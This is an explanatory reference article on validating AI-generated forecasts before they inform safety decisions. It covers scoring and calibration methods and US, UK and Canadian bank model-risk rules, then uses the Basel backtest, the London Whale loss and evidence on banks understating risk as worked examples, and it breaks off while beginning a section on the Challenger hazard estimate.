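# Validating AI-generated forecasts before they drive high-stakes safety decisions

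## What does it mean to validate an AI-generated forecast?

An AI-generated forecast is a prediction or probability from a trained model, a language model, or an AI-written risk analysis. Weather services use such forecasts to decide which stretch of coast to warn of a hurricane. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the US Department of Energy has tried using AI to draft reactor safety documents. Validating a forecast means gathering evidence on whether it is reliable enough for one stated use, and on where it stops being reliable enough.

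The term "validation" has no settled definition, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, an article on methods in medicine. People often read it as a status that a model either has or lacks, but the article says it is a mistake to treat "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. Many models that have been through some form of validation still perform poorly.

### Three kinds of AI-generated forecast

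The most familiar kind of AI-generated forecast comes from a model trained to predict one particular thing. The weather models GraphCast, PanguWeather and FourCastNet, for example, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. Each takes the current state of the atmosphere and computes the state some hours later, and feeding the result back in extends the forecast to a week or more. Such models are convenient to check. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) started all three from past dates and compared the output with the weather that followed. Anyone with the computing power can do the same for thousands of dates.

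A language model can also give a probability in answer to a question in ordinary words, such as how likely a ceasefire is to last until March. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes the usual setup as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents. These systems are now very good. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting a wide variety of events, for the first time. The scope of the system being tested is harder to define, because the same system will produce a probability for an election, an epidemic or a dam failure.

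An AI can also write a whole risk analysis or build a simulation. In March the Department of Energy (2026) reported that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licensing material in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then reviewed the draft, and the department's announcement praises its "quality, rigor, and depth". However, according to a department spokesperson cited in Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the reviewer thought the draft was about as good as a "Revision 0" document, or first issue, and the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the plant's safety margin. Such a document has no single number that an outcome could confirm or refute, and the accidents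 it describes will hopefully never happen.

Existing rulebooks fit some of the three kinds better than others. NASA's handbook for models and simulations (2026) distinguishes cases in which AI is the model, produces inputs for a model, or automates a step of the modelling work. NASA expects its ordinary rules for models to mostly apply where the AI predicts how a real system will respond, and to apply less to chatbots and transcription tools. An AI-written hazard analysis is hard to classify this way because a generative tool writes the text, but engineers read it for its predictions.

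### Verification, validation, scoring and monitoring

Verification checks that a model matches its specification. If a flood model takes rainfall in millimetres and a programmer has entered inches, verification should catch the error. Validation compares the model with the real world. A flood model with flawless code still fails validation if its equations do not describe how rivers behave. NASA defines validation in terms of the model's purpose, as determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

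The reactor document shows why verification and validation need separate names. The expert checked the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. Most of these checks are closer to verification. A draft could pass all of them and still be wrong about the reactor, because it would repeat any errors in the source analysis, which was itself preliminary.

The two are harder to separate for trained models, because nobody wrote down the rules that the model follows. NASA therefore focuses heavily on the training data. Its handbook recommends evidence that there are enough data to fit the model, that they include both normal and abnormal conditions, that the developers have looked for coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the model will perform poorly on noisy real inputs. Outsiders often cannot get this evidence. Even when a developer publishes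 a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data may stay private, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible, according to the handbook.

Scoring means comparing forecasts with what then happened. It supplies much of the evidence for validation but cannot supply all of it, because a score describes only the cases that somebody scored. Monitoring continues the comparison after people have begun to rely on the forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking regulators issued in April 2026, gives the reason: clients, products, data and markets change, and a model that performed well at approval may stop doing so. (The guidance leaves generative AI out of its scope.)

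Two terms have different meanings in different fields. Weather services use "verification" to mean scoring forecasts, and NASA's engineers use "calibration" to mean tuning a model's parameters until it agrees with data. Here, "calibration" has its statistical meaning, defined below.

### Why validation is always for a use

When Pasche and colleagues did their study, the best AI weather models already matched or beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, on overall summary scores. The researchers compared three AI models with it on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, when temperatures reached 49.6°C, breaking Canada's record by 4.6 degrees, and more than 1,400 people died. For forecasts up to six and a half days ahead, the physics-based model had smaller errors across the region than any of the AI models, although its errors are larger than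 theirs in an ordinary summer. A likely reason is that the AI models had to extrapolate, because their training data contained almost nothing like this event. The AI models did substantially better than the physics-based one on a winter storm in the same year. For a humid heatwave in South Asia in 2023, they did not output all the variables needed to assess the danger to health in detail.

Three events are a small sample, and the researchers advise care with the exact figures. Still, an emergency planner who wanted heat warnings and had only the average scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about June 2021.

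Changing when a forecast is made can change its use just as much. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review, covers models that estimate which patients will become acutely confused. Some run once, on admission. Others update throughout the stay to predict the next twelve hours, and may look stronger partly because they use measurements taken close to onset. The admission model may still be the useful one because it leaves time for prevention, so ranking the two by a common score would be misleading.

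Language models raise the same problem over a wider range of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but considers it an open problem how quickly that success declines on other types. One type is the conditional question, such as how the chance of a market crash changes if a particular party wins. Most safety decisions involve conditional questions because they compare what would happen with and without some precaution.

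The medical statistician Ben Van Calster and colleagues state the strongest form of the argument in the title of an article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patient populations and measurement methods differ between places and change over time, so a model's performance at one site in one year cannot establish how it will perform elsewhere. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* makes a narrower claim, that nobody can validate a model universally but one can validate it for a precisely specified context. Even then, the context may drift. The narrower claim seems right, because the broad slogan could discourage people from testing at all. Van Calster and colleagues do not want that outcome and call for more validation studies and fewer new models.

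NASA calls the region of inputs over which a model's results compare well with reality its "domain of validation." The model will usually still run on inputs outside that region, and nothing in its output will show that they were outside. Someone therefore has to record where the domain ends and check whether a proposed use falls inside it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events given a 20% probability should happen. Discrimination is how well a forecast separates cases in which the event happens from cases in which it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives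 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Neither property guarantees the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same, but a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no major surgery.

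The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten events, and two of them happen. Those two contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each, and the other eight contribute (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each. The total is 1.6, so the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't score 0, because the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

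A colleague gives 40% to five of the events, including the two that happen, and 0% to the other five. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts give some information about which events are more likely, and the score improves to 0.12. If the colleague had divided every probability by 100, the ranking would have been just as good, but the score would have been 0.198, almost exactly the score for giving all ten events 0%.

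Statisticians like the Brier score because a forecaster cannot improve the expected result by shading the truth. If the real probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. Measures with this property are called proper. Plain accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, generally lacks it: for an event that happens once in a hundred cases, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

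The last term of the formula, q(1 − q), is small when the event is rare. At q = 0.2 it equals 0.16, the first forecaster's score. At q = 0.01 it is 0.0099, so someone who knows only that the event is rare, and gives 1% to every case, gets a score that looks excellent. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple baseline. The percentage improvement over the baseline is the forecast's skill, so the colleague's 0.12 against 0.16 is a skill of 25%.

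Ten events are also far too few to establish calibration. Even if the true probability of each were 10%, there would be about a one in five chance that exactly two of them happened.

### Base rates and false alarms

The base rate, which is how often the event happens in the population in question, has a large effect on how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose the event happens in 1% of 10,000 cases, and a model catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about 15% of its 585 alarms will be correct.

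That figure can change even if the model doesn't. With the same 90% and 5%, 82% of alarms are right if a fifth of cases are real, but fewer than 2% are right if one case in a thousand is real. A developer who tests a model on a sample where real cases are much more common than in practice will therefore see a far higher share of correct alarms than the eventual users will. In the ADNEX test, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, but that proportion varies between hospitals.

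Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUROC correctly measures how well a model separates events from non-events, however rare the events are, but that no AUROC value can show whether a model is worth using. They therefore reject some researchers' conclusion that the AUROC is misleading for rare events because it can be high while most alarms are false.

### When a forecast should trigger action

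Whether 15% is good enough depends on what action the alarm triggers. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real case, which is lost if the case is missed, and let H be the harm of acting on a false alarm. If p is the probability that the case is real, acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(H + B). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

Surgeons often use that 10% threshold with ADNEX when they choose between advanced and conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 5%, they would accept up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. The range reflects different views of the harms, so more data on the model's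 accuracy would not remove it.

The same reasoning applies to the 585 alarms. Acting on all of them produces a benefit of 90B and a harm of 495H, so it beats doing nothing only if B is more than 5.5 times H. Acting on all 10,000 cases would catch the ten misses but add 9,405 false positives, so it beats acting on the alarms alone only if B is more than about 940 times H. Between those two ratios, acting on the model's alarms is better than acting on every case or on none. If the response is a second look at a patient's chart, an alarm that is wrong 85% of the time can be well worth having. If acting on a false alarm does a third as much harm as a miss, it would be better to switch the alarm off.

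Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of calculation, called net benefit, alongside the AUROC and a calibration plot, and they object to papers that claim a model can guide decisions on the basis of good statistics alone. The threshold also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a model assigns a 10% risk to patients whose true risk is 2%, a surgeon who operates on them expecting nine needless operations for each useful one will instead perform forty-nine.

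## How do banks check their models, and has it worked?

Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much a trading portfolio could lose in a day, and which payments are probably fraudulent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that underestimated how often investments would fall in value together. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* blames part of the losses in the crisis on a lack of independent challenge to those models.

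In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on managing model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance cited earlier on why to keep monitoring a model.

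Both texts aim to limit model risk, the expected harm from acting on model outputs that are wrong or misused. SR 11-7 traces this harm to two main causes: fundamental errors in the model, and people using a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstanding its limits. A bank that only looks for errors in the model will miss the second cause.

### The inventory and the ranking

Banks start with an inventory, because a bank cannot check a model it doesn't know it has. SR 11-7 told banks to list models in use, in development and recently retired. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice and recommends that it hold enough information for the bank to understand its model risk, both for each model and in total. The total matters because several models may rely on the same data or assumption, so one mistake can make them all wrong at once.

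The bank then ranks its models by materiality. Under SR 26-2, this depends on the model's exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions, and on the model's purpose. Exposure can be measured, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps the bank control its financial risks or satisfy a regulator generally ranks higher. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to record that it exists, watch its performance, and notice if people start using it for something more important.

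The guidance counts complexity separately, as part of "inherent risk," along with data quality and the number of assumptions. A simple formula that decides how much capital a bank holds can therefore need more checking than a complex neural network that sorts its mail. The weakness is that the bank ranks its own models and has a reason to give low ranks to those that would be expensive to validate.

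### Effective challenge and the three parts of validation

Both texts rely on "effective challenge", which is criticism of a model by people who can get it changed. SR 11-7 says this depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst who finds a serious error but can't delay the launch has competence without influence. The head of the trading desk has influence, but may earn a larger bonus if the model's risk estimate is low.

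Validation has three parts, and the first is a review of the model's conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. With an older statistical model, they can compare the equations with economic theory. A neural network has no such equations, and SR 26-2 says that measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same data, because they may share the same errors.

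The second part is outcomes analysis, which this reference calls scoring. SR 11-7 describes a backtest as comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, at a frequency that matches the forecast's horizon. A bank can test forecasts of one-day losses every day, but it has to wait a year to test a forecast of defaults over one year. The bank sets limits on acceptable error beforehand and should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if the results consistently fall outside them.

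Banks monitor a model after approving it by repeating these checks. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. It also warned that validation is especially important when conditions are good, because risk estimates can become too optimistic and recent data may contain little sign of stress. The AI weather models had a similar problem with the 2021 heatwave. SR 26-2 keeps the general advice to watch for changing conditions but drops the warning about good conditions.

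### Unfinished checks and hidden code

SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before it has been fully validated in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and set controls such as a cap on the model's use or closer monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but they only help if somebody enforces them, and the urgency that justified the exception also gives the bank a reason not to.

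Many banks also buy models from vendors who keep the code, data or methods secret. Under SR 11-7, banks needed to validate bought models as much as their own. SR 26-2 still treats this validation as important, and advises banks to learn what they can about a model's design, development data and performance, then compare its output with real outcomes. A bank can make that comparison without seeing any code, but judging how the model will behave in conditions that have not yet occurred is much harder, because that depends on the hidden parts.

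The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), notes that the 2011 guidance also expected banks to get evidence from vendors of how they had developed a model, and to plan for losing the vendor. The revised guidance does not explicitly require a contingency plan. In September 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a proposal about third-party risk more broadly (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the deadline.

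### What changed in 2026

The two texts differ most on independence, enforceability and scope.

SR 11-7 generally called for validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidance also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 calls only for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the bank's organisational structure. This has some merit, because a separate department with no expertise can approve a bad model, and in a small organisation the only people who understand a model may be the ones who built it. But an outsider can more easily check whether the reviewer reports to the developer's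 boss than judge how rigorous the review was.

The 2011 guidance was formally non-binding, but it repeatedly referred to what supervisors expected, and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. SR 26-2 removes the ambiguity by stating that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still object to dangerous practices, but has to show that they are dangerous. Showing that a bank skipped its annual review is no longer enough, and the new guidance doesn't call for one.

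Similarly, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the two agencies told examiners in August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

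SR 26-2 also has a narrower scope. SR 11-7 had no minimum size, although the FDIC's version, FDIC (2024), generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, like that in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

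SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) as well as generative AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers only the first of the three kinds of AI-generated forecast. It applies to a neural network trained to estimate a borrower's chance of default, but not to a language model that gives a probability for the same borrower or to a risk analysis written by an AI.

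### What regulators have done about generative AI since

In SR 26-2, the agencies still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine the right safeguards for anything the guidance leaves out. In the accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), they also said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

By June, examiners had started asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Examiners may therefore use these materials at many of the smaller banks to which SR 26-2 largely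 doesn't apply.

The most substantial response was the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November 2026. The title uses the government's new name for artificial intelligence, adopted after an executive order that autumn. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments could therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

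This is also a good way to rank AI-generated forecasts, because technical sophistication is a poor guide to what will happen if a forecast is wrong. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

It is a weak replacement for the missing rules, though. Morrison Foerster stress that it creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It treats the principles of model risk management as possibly instructive, and lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to each use. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. That is compatible with strict checks on high-risk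 uses, but the US agencies have not yet said what those checks must include.

The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency discloses this in a footnote but does not describe how the reviewer checked the text.

### The British and Canadian versions

Britain and Canada use the same basic method but do not exclude generative AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published its statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to compensate for a model's weaknesses. Banks must also make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

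The American texts, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, whereas Britain's SS1/23 also allows qualitative output. A system that reads a company's accounts and writes "high risk" could therefore count as a model under the British definition even if it never gave a number.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes methods based on AI and machine learning. Like the others, it calls for more checking of riskier models.

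| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011–2026) | SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Banks of all sizes, with a $1 billion threshold at the FDIC | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks with approved internal capital models | Federally regulated banks and insurers |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exclusion | AI methods expressly included |
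| Output that counts | Quantitative | Quantitative | Quantitative or qualitative | Results of any model, including AI |

The British and Canadian texts show that a regulator can put AI under ordinary model rules. Their broad definitions of a model require banks to test language models but don't specify how, so the texts aren't evidence that banks know how to validate them.

### A worked example: the Basel backtest

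Regulators did supply the test for one type of model. Banks with large trading operations estimate their "value at risk", a limit that their losses should exceed only rarely. Losses should exceed a 99% one-day limit on one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a simple backtest based on how many times losses exceeded the limit in the last 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

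A correct model should have 2.5 breaches a year on average, but luck will move the number up and down. If breaches on different days are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four breaches, the probabilities are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model will leave the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck alone.

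Now suppose the bank's 99% limit is really a 98% limit, so losses exceed it twice as often as the bank claims. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives the chance that the faulty model will pass. The table also includes a model that is wrong by a factor of three.

| What the "99%" limit really is | Green (0–4 breaches) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as claimed | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
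| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that understates the frequency of large losses by half will stay in the green zone about 44% of the time, compared with 89% for a correct model. A year of good results therefore only about doubles the odds in favour of the correct model over the flawed one. A red result is much more informative, because a correct model produces one only about once in 4,000 years. A supervisor who sees ten breaches in a year can be fairly sure that something is wrong.

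More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, an alarm at fifteen breaches would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the 98% model about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank's investments and the markets will have changed. For events much rarer than one day in a hundred, no realistic record would be long enough.

The backtest also ignores the size of each loss. A bank that exceeds its limit by a dollar on four days gets the same result as one that nearly fails on four days. The test doesn't distinguish breaches scattered over the year from breaches on consecutive days, although a cluster suggests that the model responds too slowly when markets become turbulent. It also can't detect a limit that is far too high, because losses will never exceed it and the model will stay in the green zone.

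The Basel Committee knew the test was weak and did not rely on it alone. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average estimated loss over ten days, however well its model did in the backtest. The multiplier rose in steps through the yellow zone, from 3.4 at five breaches to 3.85 at nine, and reached 4 in the red zone. The current Basel standard uses a different measure of loss and smaller multipliers, but keeps the three zones.

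### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. Its positions were so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who built them, the London Whale. The episode is a useful test of the American system because SR 11-7 was already in force and JPMorgan had a group responsible for reviewing models.

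In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for several days. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model for the office, which halved the office's estimated risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The new model ended the breach, but the positions were no safer, and the traders kept adding to them.

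JPMorgan's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff had to copy data from one to another by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct calculation would be 1/2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 1/5, or 20%. The error halved the apparent changes and probably made the portfolio look much less volatile than it was.

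The man who designed the model had never built a value-at-risk model before. The reviewers did only limited backtesting of their own and relied on the developer's results. They noticed the manual spreadsheets but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, which it never did. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook problems.

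The bank had the review group, documented model and formal approval that SR 11-7 calls for. But its reviewers lacked the influence that effective challenge needs, because their condition had no effect once the model was in use. SR 26-2 now excludes spreadsheet arithmetic. That exclusion would probably not have exempted this model, which applied statistical theory, even though the costly mistake was in the arithmetic.

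Proper scoring should have caught an error this large. JPMorgan's measure was a 95% limit, so losses should have exceeded it on one day in twenty. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses would exceed half that limit on about one day in five, which would be obvious within two or three months. But scoring requires honestly reported results, and the traders were also reporting values for their positions that made the losses look smaller. JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted those values. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average risk for the first quarter as $129 million, up from $67 million.

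The spreadsheet was not the only cause of the loss. Even an accurate estimate of daily risk would not have shown how hard it would be to sell such a huge position. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The managers had many other warnings, but they explained them away or raised the limits.

### Do banks understate their risks?

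One scandal is weak evidence of how banks normally behave. Better evidence comes from Basel II, a set of international rules that from 2007 allowed many European banks to calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Lower estimates meant a bank could hold less capital, and capital is expensive, so banks had a direct financial incentive to make their estimates low.

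Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Journal of Finance, 2022). Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old rules. The banks' regulatory estimates of the chance of default were too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an earlier version of the paper. That is a large error because most business borrowers have only a small chance of defaulting in a given year.

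Two findings suggest that the understatement of risk was not just an innocent result of banks building their models in good years, before the financial crisis. Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the regulatory models estimated. The understatement was also larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

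Matthew Plosser and João Santos's *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) compares different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk. This is possible because several banks in the United States often share one large loan and each makes its own estimate, so differences between the estimates cannot come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. Across a whole portfolio the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. The study does not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show whose were right, but honest disagreement about a borrower should not depend on how much the lender needs capital.

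The same pattern appears in trading risk, where outcomes are known daily. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own stated limits more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress, which is when accurate estimates matter most.

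Some banks overstate their risk rather than understate it. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, published in 2008 by Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang, covered 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Losses should have exceeded correct 99% limits on about 74 of those days but exceeded the banks' limits on only two, so the banks had greatly overstated their risk. In 2002, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found that the limits at six large American banks were also mostly too cautious, although the losses that did exceed them were large and came close together. They also found that a simple statistical model of each bank's past profits and losses predicted risk about as well as the bank's own elaborate system.

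These results are compatible if banks respond to the incentives created by the rules and their own circumstances. A breach is visible and embarrassing, and it can raise a bank's capital requirement, so a bank with plenty of capital may prefer a limit that it will never exceed. A bank short of capital gains more from a low estimate of risk today. Understating default risk is even safer for the bank, because defaults are rare and take years to accumulate. This explanation is an inference from several studies of different countries and periods, but it fits them better than the idea that banks always understate risk or that their errors are random.

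### Is there a case for the regime?

Most of these studies test whether banks' estimates are accurate, not whether model checks improve them. The estimates might have been much worse without validation. There is no clean comparison group, because banks were not randomly assigned to follow SR 11-7 and the guidance reached all the large American banks at once.

The best evidence that the regime works comes from inspections by outsiders. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital, by about €275 billion, or 12%. So inspectors with access and authority can find faults and get them fixed. The size of the correction also means the banks' own validators had let a lot through, although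 some of the increase came from stricter interpretation of the rules rather than from errors.

Defenders of the 2026 revision argue that the old guidance took effort away from the models that mattered, because validators will spend their time on paperwork if every spreadsheet might count as a model and need an annual review. A column in American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new text for making room for responsible innovation. The column agrees that applying the old rules rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit without replacing it.

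The argument for ranking models is strong, and nothing in the evidence supports putting as much effort into trivial models as dangerous ones. The case for making the checks less independent is much weaker. In the London Whale affair and the studies of default estimates, the problem was that people who benefited from a low number had too much influence over it. The Basel Committee drew a similar conclusion in 2017, when it limited how far banks can reduce their capital requirements with their own models. Once that limit is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas give.

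### From financial loss to physical safety

Much of this also applies to forecasts about floods, patients or machinery. Any organisation can list its models, rank them by what depends on them, and give a reviewer the power to block a model's use. The evidence on incentives applies too. A bank that gets a high risk estimate has to hold more capital, and a plant operator who gets one may have to shut down for repairs. Both would prefer a lower estimate, so neither should make the final decision on whether the model is right. The false valuations at JPMorgan are a reason to have someone other than the forecaster record the outcomes as well.

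The statistics carry over less well to safety forecasts. Even with the 250 outcomes a trading desk produces each year, a seriously wrong model has a good chance of passing the Basel test. A dam may not fail once in a century. If an organisation copies the Basel zones with far less data, a green result will be almost no evidence that its model is sound.

Banks can also absorb some model error with money. If a loss is twice the estimate, capital covers it, and the shareholders who lose that capital chose to take the risk. Engineers similarly build walls higher than the forecast flood. But many safety decisions, such as whether to evacuate a town, are yes or no, so there is no quantity to increase to provide a margin of this kind. The people in the town also did not choose the model, and SR 26-2, which defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, offers no way to weigh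 the harm to them.

Banks are allowed to use a model before validation is complete, and this is the riskiest part of their approach to copy. A bank can limit its potential losses by trying an untested credit model on a small number of loans. A hospital can sometimes limit the risk in a similar way by starting on one ward, where staff continue their usual checks. But there may be no way to start small with a decision such as whether to keep a reactor running.

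## Why did engineering hazard estimates prove wrong?

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They have no outcomes to check their estimate against, so they build it from component tests, records of similar machines, equations and judgement. An AI that drafts a risk analysis has to work from the same materials. People made the five estimates below without AI, and inquiries and researchers have since worked out what was wrong with them.

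### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

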